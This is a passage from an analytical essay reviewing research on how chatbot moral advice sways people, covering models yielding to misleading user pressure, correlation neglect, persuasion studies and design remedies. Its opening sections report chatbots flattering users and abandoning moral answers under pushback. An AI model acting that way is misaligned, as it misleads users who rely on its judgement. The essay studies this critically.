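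Kim and Flanigan checked whether difficulty or ambiguity explained their results. Among answers the models had given with high confidence, misleading pressure still changed 41.2% of moral answers, compared with 19.3% of factual ones. On questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed, it changed 34.3% of moral answers and 28.2% of factual ones. These checks suggest that uncertainty does not fully explain why models give way on moral questions. They do not fix the problem with comparing helpful and misleading pressure, because the approved answer can be wrong even when models are confident and agree with one another.

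The contrast with factual questions also varies by model. Overall, the models followed helpful factual pressure more often than misleading pressure, but three of the nine did the reverse. The overall difference came largely from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral's 24B model. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

A narrower finding, which does not depend on the approved answers, is that some models abandoned a large share of their moral answers when told only that others disagreed. GPT-4o-mini did so in more than 60% of cases and GPT-4o in about 14%. A user who persists may therefore get the advice she wanted from one chatbot but not from another.

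### Counting one account twice

In the last step, the user commits correlation neglect by treating the chatbot's agreement as independent support. A reader who finds a story more credible because two newspapers printed the same agency report makes the same mistake of counting one source twice.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the manager begins with no view, giving a 50% chance that keeping quiet is right. As she writes her sympathetic account, her own wording moves her to 60%. The chatbot reads the account and gives an answer that she takes to mean 69%. She can combine independent pieces of evidence from an even starting point by converting each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and adding the results.

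| Judgement that keeping quiet is right | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before she writes | 0 | 50% |
| After she writes her account | 0.41 | 60% |
| The chatbot's answer to the account | 0.80 | 69% |
| Both added as if independent | 1.21 | 77% |

She has moved from 50% to 77% without learning any new facts about the case. If the chatbot's answer reflects only her slant and its tendency to please, she should still be at 50%. If it has added something sound, such as a good reason to deal with harmless slips informally, then 69% may be right, since that figure already reflects her account. Neither possibility justifies 77%. If she pastes the same message into two more chatbots, gets the same answer and counts each as new evidence, she will reach 88% and then 94%.

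Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly apart from one false assumption. Suppose a person forms a hypothesis and tells a chatbot, which then supplies examples chosen to fit that hypothesis. She assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the world and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Let *d*₀ be what she knew at first and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have offered and the examples she might have received, the probability she gives to any hypothesis *h* does not change:

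E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

A large group of such people would be no closer to the truth after talking to the chatbot, but each would grow steadily surer of the hypothesis she happened to start with. This would happen even if none of them were vain or biased.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people who had to discover the rule behind a series of number triples, beginning with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people suspect something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. When a chatbot showed random triples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. When GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally does, only 5.9% did, about as few as when it was told to confirm each person's guess (8.4%). The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberate flattery did. This puzzle had a known answer, and a moral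 adviser offers reasons instead of number triples. But the manager is in a worse position than the participants, because she will never see a counterexample that proves her wrong.

#### When advice does harm

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect makes people worse off with advice than without it. In their model, the person and the AI each know part of a common pool of information. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. They divide the effect of advice into two parts:

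benefit of advice = value of the AI's additional information − cost of using it badly.

The value of the AI's advice is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get from adding the AI's information to the person's own. The person may fall short of that ideal, and the advice does harm when the shortfall is greater than the value. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the less the AI can add and the more the person can count twice. The best arrangement therefore changes as the AI improves, and how it changes depends on the overlap.

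| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI advice, then AI alone |
| Middle | Person alone, then person with AI advice, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

A simpler calculation than theirs shows where the harm comes from. Suppose a person estimates something by averaging *h* equally reliable clues, each with an independent error of variance 1. An AI averages *a* clues, *s* of which are also hers. She pools the two averages as if all *h* + *a* clues were different, so the shared ones count double. The variance of her error is then

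1 / *h* without advice, and (*h* + *a* + 2*s*) / (*h* + *a*)² with it.

With four clues, her variance is 0.25. Advice from an AI with two clues reduces it to 0.17 if she has neither of them already and to 0.22 if she has one, but raises it to 0.28 if she has both. In general, if she has *h* clues and the AI has *a*, of which they share *s*, the advice makes her less accurate when *s* / *a* is greater than ½ + *a* / (2*h*). In this example, the advice never makes her less accurate if they share less than half of the AI's clues, and an AI with more clues can share a larger proportion of them before its advice makes her less accurate.

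Amin and colleagues' model is theoretical and assumes that decisions can be scored against a true state of the world, so it applies most directly to the factual parts of a moral question. It also treats the AI's information as fixed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adjusts its answer to the user. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI becomes more capable, as long as it keeps drawing on the same sources. A more capable AI would therefore not solve the manager's problem if it still had only her message to go on.

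However, the overlap varies with what she asks. The chatbot may have much more information than she does about how drug errors happen and what reporting systems are for, and she can gain from that even if she combines it clumsily with her own knowledge. But its only information about this nurse and this ward is what she has typed. She might therefore learn something useful about medication errors and, in the same conversation, become too sure that this error can stay between her and the nurse.

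## How AI advice changes people's moral judgements

Bad advice would do the ward manager little harm if she could recognise it. She could follow the chatbot when the facts supported its verdict and ignore it when her own wording had produced it. According to the fourth premise, she cannot reliably do this. Researchers can test the premise by giving people moral advice that supports different verdicts and checking whether they follow good advice more than bad. Most experiments so far have tested only whether advice changes people's judgements at all.

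### Good advice and bad advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested advice from the earliest public version of ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release. They asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers did not separate the effect of wording from random variation, so the contradictions may have been framing effects, noise or both.

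The researchers kept three answers for each verdict and showed each of 1,851 US residents one of the six, along with either the standard trolley case or the footbridge version, in which someone must push a stranger to his death. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and the rest that it came from a moral adviser. The two cases, two verdicts, two named sources and three versions of each verdict made 24 conditions.

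People approved of the sacrifice more often after reading advice in favour of it, in both cases and under both labels. In the footbridge case, where most people normally judge the sacrifice to be wrong, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. The label made little difference, though people may have given slightly less weight to advice labelled as ChatGPT's in the footbridge case (*p* = 0.054).

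Because Krügel and colleagues assigned the advice at random, the difference in judgements must come from the advice or from how they selected people for the analysis. Random assignment also means that about half of the participants received the wrong advice, whichever verdict is right. Let *b* be the share of people who judge correctly without advice, *g* the share after good advice and *w* the share after bad advice. Advice that is good half the time improves judgement on average only if

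*g* − *b* > *b* − *w*,

so good advice must help more than bad advice harms. This test can be useful even without an answer key. If advice for and against the sacrifice moves people equally far from their unadvised judgement, there is no average improvement, whichever verdict is correct. But Krügel and colleagues had no unadvised group, so nobody can apply the test to their results.

Another problem is that the analysis included only 767 of the 1,851 participants. The researchers excluded the other 59% because, at the end of the study, they could not identify who had advised them or what the advice had been. The researchers had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the results. It may still have enlarged the effect, because people who skimmed the advice would tend to fail these questions, and the advice would probably have influenced them less.

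People may also misremember advice as agreeing with their own verdict. Suppose, with invented figures, that the advice has no effect and half of each group approves of the sacrifice. If 50% of those who agree with their advice later recall it correctly, but only 30% of those who disagree do, then 40% of participants remain in the analysis. Among them, 62.5% of those advised in favour approve of the sacrifice, compared with 37.5% of those advised against it, a 25-point gap created by the selection alone. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility makes the size of the original effect uncertain.

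#### Where advice had no effect

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added an unadvised group and kept everyone in the analysis. First, 111 Japanese adults judged both trolley cases without advice. A few weeks later, another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four questions, two of which were not about morality. GPT-4 had written arguments for both answers to each question, and Ikeda chose ones that eight students had rated about equally persuasive. Again, some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from an expert.

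Without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley, and advice moved people towards whichever verdict it supported. Only 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger, and advice had no detectable effect on that judgement. Neither result shows that people followed good advice more than bad advice.

Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not shift a judgement driven by strong negative feelings, and says the unadvised group revealed this. But Krügel and colleagues found a large difference between people advised for and against pushing the stranger, a comparison that doesn't need an unadvised group, so the two studies disagree. They used different populations and different advice, and Krügel and colleagues excluded most of their sample. Ikeda could also have missed a modest effect, because each condition had only about 113 people. The unadvised group is also an imperfect baseline, because its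 111 members judged the two trolley cases in succession, and the order of such cases can affect judgements.

One of Ikeda's other questions came closer to having one answer that was better than the other. It asked participants to choose a surgeon for an urgent operation, either a man with 20 years' experience or a woman with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man. Advice to choose him raised that share, whereas advice to choose the woman changed it little. If her longer experience made her the better choice, bad advice changed people's choices more than good advice did.

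Bad advice may have changed more answers without being more convincing, because it had more room to do so. Since 78% already favoured the woman, good advice could raise that share by at most 22 points, while bad advice could lower it by as much as 78. The same limit applies to moral questions, so where most people already judge well, an adviser who is right half the time can do much more harm than good.

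#### Advice that reverses itself

In the studies above, each person heard only one side. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US military cadets both sides in turn. The cadets had worked for three months in a command simulation with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose among five ways to distribute deaths in an imaginary war. The options ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians surviving (about 6 million deaths) to the reverse (about 4 million deaths).

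After the cadets had answered once, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and 30 of them changed their answers. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 28 returned to their original answers, so the two recommendations had no net effect on the quality of their judgement, whichever answer was best.

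The cadets responded differently to the two recommendations. About a third finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first answer had, and only one finished with an answer that protected civilians less. Many had resisted the first recommendation because soldiers, unlike civilians, sign up to fight. This might be a sign that people can tell good moral advice from bad, or the cadets may have preferred advice that suited their existing view, since most of their first answers already leaned towards civilians or compromise. The second recommendation also had the advantage of being the last thing they read. Tossell and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they gave everyone the advice in the same order and had no unadvised group.

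At first, the robot prompted 49% of cadets to change their answers and the human adviser prompted 48%. The groups were so small, though, that a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction would be hard to rule out.

### Whether people respond to the reasons or the verdict

In the experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, advice that contradicted accepted moral norms was more persuasive when it came with reasons. A hidden experimenter played recordings in a synthetic voice, which participants believed to be an AI. One group heard only its answers, and another also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A third group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The scripted answer went against the norm in 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

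The AI that gave reasons influenced participants as much as the six actors did, while the AI that gave none influenced them clearly less. Participants answered aloud and then in writing, which helped show how sincere their agreement was. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People seem to have agreed with the actors partly to avoid standing out, and with the AI because its reasons had some effect on their views.

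These results call for caution because the paper describes its measure of conformity inconsistently. A low score is supposed to mean strong conformity, but the score is the distance from "predicted" answers that reportedly came from the unadvised group, so a low score would actually mean independence from the advice. The researchers presumably measured distance from the scripted answers instead, which fits the interviews. The paper is also unclear about whether the scripted answers favoured or opposed sacrificing people.

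*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, however, found that advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with reasons. The results may differ because people already regard ChatGPT as competent, while participants who heard an unfamiliar robotic voice wanted reasons to take it seriously. Several of those who heard only its answers told interviewers that the system must be undertrained. Neither result shows that people use reasons to filter out bad advice.

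People notice an adviser's reasons when choosing whom to ask. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* compared three advisers that matched a participant's measured values in their reasons only, their recommendation only, or both. Participants chose the adviser that matched only in its reasons 10 percentage points more often than the one that matched only in its recommendation, and 8 points more often than the one that matched in both. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference between these last two shifted 13 points towards the adviser that matched in both.

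This shows which adviser people want, but not whose advice changes their minds, because nobody measured the participants' own verdicts before and after the replies. It also suggests that people may listen to a bad recommendation if it appeals to their values. If the manager cares about loyalty, she may be willing to listen to a chatbot that appeals to loyalty, whether it recommends reporting or staying silent.

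An AI can also contribute reasons to a discussion without pressing for a verdict. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 university students discuss whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, pedestrians or everyone equally. Some groups had three students, and others had two students and GPT-5, which concealed that it was an AI. It played either a supportive teammate who sought consensus or a contrarian who questioned assumptions.

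Students with the supportive teammate made more claims that included both reasons and conditions or limits. The contrarian teammate modestly widened the range of moral concerns students raised, and both kinds of AI kept the discussion closer to its topic. But the students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views. An AI can therefore influence how people discuss a moral question without much effect on what they decide. The comparison with the all-human groups is slightly uneven because replacing a student with an AI also left one fewer person in the conversation. Neither AI was meant to argue for a particular answer, so the small effect on final choices does not show that the students would have resisted bad advice.

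### How long the influence lasts

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, and another to reason as a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall result. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

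All the dilemmas involved a harmful act. In ten of them the harm served a greater good, so the two theories disagreed, and in the other ten it did not, so both theories rejected the act. Comparing the two sets separates a person's concern for consequences from a general reluctance to cause harm. Let *C* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *I* the share when they disagree. The standard method estimates her inclinations as

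utilitarian: *U* = *C* − *I*

deontological: *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*).

If she rejects nine of the ten acts that serve no greater good and six of the ten that do, then *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. The method cannot score someone who answers as a perfect utilitarian, because *U* would be 1 and the formula for *D* would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a few such people.

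The table gives the average inclinations, rescaled so that the typical spread between people is roughly 1.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

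Each chatbot strengthened participants' inclination toward the position it argued for. After two weeks, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. A second experiment with 274 Americans included a group that received no advice and found similar immediate effects.

Both chatbots succeeded, although they reasoned from principles that recommend opposite answers in the ten contested dilemmas. At most one of the two answers to each dilemma can be right, so the experiment again shows that people responded to advice, but not that they preferred the better advice.

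Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. The first experiment supports a narrower claim, because the final test reused the 20 dilemmas people had discussed. Participants could have remembered some of their conclusions without changing how they would approach a new case.

The second experiment also asked about 11 public policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot reduced people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 by strengthening their deontological inclination. They found no such indirect effect for the utilitarian chatbot. These estimates depend partly on a correlation between people's inclinations and their political views, neither of which the researchers assigned at random. The estimates alone do not show that talking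 to the deontological chatbot made people less likely overall to vote for the policies.

#### Lasting change from a five-minute chat

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report lasting effects from much shorter conversations. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight pieces of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, a chatbot spent five minutes arguing for leniency if the person had rated the behaviour above 5, or for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After the other four, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

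Among the 26 people with ratings in both directions and a follow-up two weeks later, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the chat and was 4.7 at the follow-up. The average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings in the neutral condition stayed close to 5.4 throughout.

Those figures overstate how clearly the chatbot caused a lasting change. When people repeat their ratings, very high and very low ones tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion, because some of the original extremity was noise. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks like the chatbot's influence because the chatbot also always pushed towards the middle. In the neutral condition, high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out in the average.

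Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating high and low ratings in the neutral condition as well. Immediately after the chats, ratings had changed more when the chatbot argued than when it did not, so the short-term effect is probably real. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell without any persuasion, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it means that the difference between the two conditions was shrinking. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the change from first to last rating in the two conditions for behaviour that people had initially rated about the same, which their check does not do.

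The better evidence for persistence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose two chatbots pushed similar people in different directions. Their study covers two weeks, and participants had discussed 20 dilemmas, more than most users would in one sitting. Teng and colleagues' study is still informative about the direction of influence. Their chatbot did the opposite of what a sycophantic adviser does, and people moved towards its position anyway, whether it argued for leniency or strictness.

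### Whether people notice the influence

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. This figure alone does not prove that people underestimated the advice's influence. If 60% approved of the sacrifice after advice in favour and 40% after advice against, the opposite advice might have changed the answers of as few as 20% of people, and the other 80% would be right to say that their judgement did not depend on the advice.

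The stronger evidence comes from how people thought they would have judged without advice. Krügel and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so the groups' unadvised judgements should have been roughly the same. Yet people who had read arguments for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. In three of the four comparisons, the gap between groups in these answers was not detectably smaller than the gap in their actual judgements. Either people had lost track of what they would have thought, or they did not want to admit that advice had changed their minds. They expected others to be more open to influence, estimating that only 67% would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

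Ikeda asked a similar question and used the answers to find out who is easily influenced. People who find decisions difficult and often reconsider them were more likely to report a change, and trust in AI made no detectable difference. But if people underestimate the influence of advice, this method may partly identify those who are more willing to admit they were influenced.

The cadets' explanations show how advice can affect someone who thinks she is reasoning for herself. After the first recommendation, 49% mentioned reducing the number of deaths and 33% mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the figures were 22% and 57%. Fewer than 8% ever said they were doing what the assistant had told them. Cadets who found a new reason for each new recommendation were not using their reasons to choose between the two, though the reasons may have been sincere, and advice can legitimately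 draw attention to a neglected consideration. Similarly, a participant in the AI-conformity experiment described the AI's answers as something of a hint but insisted that "the authorship was mine".

Teng and colleagues also conclude, on weaker grounds, that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. They infer this because participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. They did not ask whether participants had noticed that one of the chatbots was trying to change their ratings, and someone could notice this and still like the chatbot.

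All this concerns people's awareness of advice, whereas the fourth premise concerns their awareness of wording, but the two are connected in practice. After talking to the chatbot, the manager can compare its verdict with her original one only if she remembers hers. If she now believes she favoured silence all along, she may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation of a view it gave her.

### Influence, improvement and robustness

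An experiment can show that advice changes people's judgements (influence), makes them better (improvement) or makes them depend less on how the case is described (robustness). None of these findings implies another. The table shows what we can learn from each study about influence and improvement.

| Study | Comparison without persuasion | Influence on verdicts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | None | Measured | Not measured |
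| Ikeda | Separate, earlier survey | Measured | Only if experience makes a surgeon the better choice |
| Tossell and colleagues | Same cadets' first answers | Measured | Not measured |
| *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* | Separate group | Measured, for mostly bad advice | Not measured |
| *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jin and colleagues | Groups without an AI | Measured | Quality of the reasons only |
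| Lyu and colleagues | First answers, and a separate group in the second experiment | Measured | Not measured |
| Teng and colleagues | First ratings and neutral chats | Measured | Not measured |

There is good evidence that AI advice influences people's moral judgements, despite the weaknesses of individual studies and exceptions such as Ikeda's footbridge case, but little evidence on whether it improves them. None of these experiments shows people reliably following good moral advice more than bad, as the fourth premise predicts. However, most of them could not have detected this ability, because they had no standard for good advice or used advice of only one quality. Some people do have the ability on tasks with checkable answers, as the endoscopists in the colorectal study showed. The premise is therefore plausible for moral questions but not established.

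None of these studies measures robustness, because none varies the person's frame and the AI's frame independently. Krügel and colleagues came closest. They varied their prompts to get conflicting answers, then showed that these answers led readers to conflicting judgements. But they did not record what effect each prompt's wording had, and everyone who judged a given trolley case read the same description of it.

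To measure robustness, researchers could have some people read the ward manager's case with the question "Should I report her?" and others with "Would it be wrong to stay silent?". Some people in the study would get no advice. The rest would see a chatbot's reply to one of the two questions, chosen at random so that it matched their own question half the time. The figures below are invented and show the share of people who favour reporting the nurse.

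| Question the person reads | No advice | Chatbot was asked "Should I report her?" | Chatbot was asked "Would it be wrong to stay silent?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I report her?" | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| "Would it be wrong to stay silent?" | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Without advice, the person's question makes a difference of 20 points. If everyone gets the AI's reply to the same question, as in either of the last two columns, the difference falls to 10 points. A researcher who used only one reply would conclude that advice halves the framing effect.

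In ordinary use, however, the chatbot answers the question that the person has typed. The relevant cells are then the 40% where both read "Should I report her?" and the 60% where both read "Would it be wrong to stay silent?", and the difference is still 20 points. People rely less on their own reaction to the wording, but the chatbot's reaction to the same wording makes up for it. If effects simply add up, as they do in this example, advice makes judgements more robust only when

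(effect of the person's wording after advice) + (effect of the chatbot's wording) < (effect of the person's wording without advice),

where all three effects push in the same direction. The experiments on influence suggest that the second term can be well above zero, since a chatbot's verdict often changes what people think. They do not show whether advice reduces the first term by enough to compensate.

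## Ways to design ethical advice so that the joint judgement is more robust

Designers who want advice to reduce the effect of wording can try to change how the person decides, how the model answers, or what information the two exchange. The table lists seven measures and separates those that researchers have tried on moral questions from those borrowed from other tasks.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Tested on moral questions? | Main cost |
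|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before reading the advice | Losing track of one's own view, or accepting advice unexamined | Barely; borrowed from medicine and nutrition | Can entrench a first impression |
| Separating facts from the story | A one-sided account | Only on models | Effort and loss of privacy |
| Asking under opposed frames | The model's framing effects | Only on models | More replies to read, and false alarms |
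| Consulting several models | One model's peculiarities | Agreement only; borrowed for errors | False sense of consensus |
| Asking questions instead of giving verdicts | Deference and neglected considerations | Yes, but not for robustness | Slow, and may withhold useful advice |
| Training for consistency | The model's framing effects | Borrowed from question answering | May teach a model to ignore relevant facts |
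| Leaving the final say to a person | Unaccountable decisions | Yes, but not for robustness | Guarantees little by itself |

### Judging before reading the advice

After reading advice, many of the people Krügel and colleagues tested could not say accurately what they would have thought without it. A written record solves that problem. The ward manager should make hers before she writes to the chatbot, because composing a sympathetic account can itself move her. If she records how likely she thinks it is that reporting is right, she can later calculate how much weight she gave the advice:

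weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If she starts at 30%, the chatbot's reply amounts to 70%, and she ends at 50%, she has given the reply a weight of 0.5. She can then ask what in the reply justified moving halfway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a version of this measure to compare pathology experts' independent estimates with those they made with an AI's help. The average weight was 0.51, meaning the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since two equally accurate judges with independent errors should settle on the midpoint. But the manager should move less if the chatbot is mostly repeating her own account.

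Having to judge first can also make people examine advice more carefully. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. People in these conditions followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who simply saw the recommendation with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

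Slowing people down may not do much to reduce framing effects in ethics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers wait and consider other descriptions of a case, and the framing effects were just as large. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warned people about flattery, but the warning had little or no effect on how they judged their own conflicts. Slowing down may help people spot a bad argument in a reply without helping them notice the effect of their own wording.

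Recording a judgement can also commit people to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), three quarters of the 600 participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, and the rest served as human advisers. Some of those deciding first stated a non-binding preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, while a control group decided directly. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Stating a preference may have made people stick to it, or the advice may have been weak. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone who received advice had already stated a preference. The manager can reduce the risk by recording a probability instead of a verdict, along with the facts that would change it.

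### Separating the facts from the story

The manager's first message praised the nurse, played down the error and omitted the similar labels. A better message would list only facts that both the manager and the nurse would accept, then say what the manager doesn't know, and leave out other people's verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, models' verdicts shifted 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator. Sentences in which narrators defended themselves raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points.

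The chatbot can retell the story in the third person to give one more useful description of the case. This version should not replace the others or be treated as neutral, because changing the point of view moved models away from blaming one party and towards blaming both or neither.

The other party's account can supply facts that the first narrator left out. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) describes an early program that did this for the real case of Dax Cowart, a severely burned patient who asked his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer, his mother and hospital staff. The program repeatedly asked them whether the hospital should grant Cowart's wish, then gave them information that might change their minds.

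Asking the nurse directly is better than having a chatbot ask the manager what the nurse would say, because the manager would only be guessing. However, it takes time and may alarm the nurse. The manager should then put both accounts into one message without presenting either as her own, since the models in Klem and Peters's test often cleared whichever party was speaking. Klem and Peters did not test combined accounts, so this precaution is reasonable but unproven. The manager should also remove anything that identifies the patient or the nurse.

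### Asking under opposed frames

An advice tool could ask a model several questions about the same facts, each in a separate conversation, and show the user where the answers differ. Varying the wording can expose a framing effect that repeating one question would miss, but the variations have to be substantial. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 37.9% of dilemmas received the same verdict after minor edits but a different one when the point of view changed. A tool that tried only light paraphrases would have reported those verdicts as stable. The tool should also vary who tells the story, which option the question proposes and which option comes first.

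The number of wordings the tool needs to test depends on how easily rewording changes the verdict. If a share *r* of reasonable wordings would change it, and the tool picks *k* reasonable wordings at random, the chance that at least one changes the verdict is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

| Share of wordings that change the verdict | 2 tried | 4 tried | 8 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
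| 25% | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |

Four wordings therefore catch most badly unstable verdicts but miss many slightly unstable ones. Noise also causes false alarms. If a model gives a stray answer 3% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one of five answers will be stray, so the tool should repeat the question that produced the odd answer before it reports a framing effect.

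An advice tool that asks a model for a judgement in several ways should show where the answers disagree instead of settling the matter by majority vote. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how they asked for a judgement, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 changed the other way. This is probably because models tended to console the narrator when they weren't asked for a particular kind of answer. The majority verdict would therefore depend on which ways of asking the designer had included.

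These results show that the method can detect unstable advice, but not that people judge better after seeing the disagreement. Some might choose the answer they already wanted, which is another reason for the manager to record her view first.

### Consulting several models

Asking a second model can expose the first one's peculiarities. Pairs of the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave the same verdict on an average of 71% of dilemmas (range 63% to 77%). Their separate set of reasoning models agreed 82% of the time on dilemmas that prompted little rechecking, but only 25% of the time on harder ones that prompted a lot. So disagreement between models is a useful sign that a case is close.

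Agreement between models is harder to interpret because they may share a mistake. Measuring shared errors requires known answers, so the evidence comes from factual tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Byun and Wilder's tests, telling a model to think differently did not reliably separate its errors from people's, so prompting may not make models' errors independent of one another either.

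More advisers can also put more pressure on the person. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies this trade-off with 50 prediction tasks, in which people gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after seeing advice from AIs. The researchers recorded how often people switched to the AI's answer and how often they kept a correct answer despite bad advice. A designer of moral advice could also record switches, but could not tell which were improvements. If several models have read the same slanted message, the manager should count their agreement as little more than one opinion.

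### Advisers that ask questions

Lara and Deckers, like Landes and colleagues, object that Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would give its user little reason to question her values. They propose a Socratic assistant that tests her reasoning. The user answers first, the assistant looks for weaknesses in her answer, and she makes the final decision. The table uses invented questions to apply the six functions they describe to the ward manager.

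| Function | Question for the manager |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | What evidence do you have that a private word prevents repeated errors? |
| Clarifying concepts | Does "harmless" mean that nobody was hurt, or that nobody was at risk? |
| Testing logic | Would you apply the same rule to a nurse you disliked? |
| Testing ethical plausibility | How would you answer someone who thinks patients are owed openness about errors? |
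| Pointing out personal limitations | Are you too tired to decide this now? |
| Putting the decision into practice | If you report the error, how can you be fair to the nurse? |

Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* later developed the idea into a proposal for SocrAI, a chatbot that would use continuous questioning to improve people's ability to form moral beliefs and values.

Lara and Deckers also doubt that computers can make moral judgements, because they lack the emotional sensitivity to recognise something morally new. They imagine a man who eats mussels finding unknown animals that look like mussels. He might notice behaviour that changes how he should treat them, but Lara and Deckers expect a computer would keep treating them as mussels. They wrote this before modern chatbots existed, but the case for questioning does not depend on this doubt. Even if a computer could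 judge well, people might learn more by working through their own reasons.

However, questioning does not make an adviser neutral. Lara and Deckers want to avoid bias towards particular values, but *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that assessing whether a judgement is ethically plausible brings in moral content. An assistant can also introduce a new frame through its choice of questions. "What would a report do to her career?" and "What if this happens to the next patient?" are both fair, but they push the manager in opposite directions, so asking only one would tilt the judgement.

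Lara and Deckers suggest that an assistant could win trust by matching its language to the user's personality and emotional state. This is also risky because people readily trusted flattering chatbots in later experiments, so matching could make users less critical of the assistant's questions.

#### What the tests show

Researchers have begun to test advisers of this kind. The first experiment in *Thinking Assistants* (2023) compared how deeply people reflected on a choice between professional success and work-life balance when the assistant asked questions, provided information, did both or did neither. Deeper reflection would be a benefit, but it does not necessarily make a judgement more robust.

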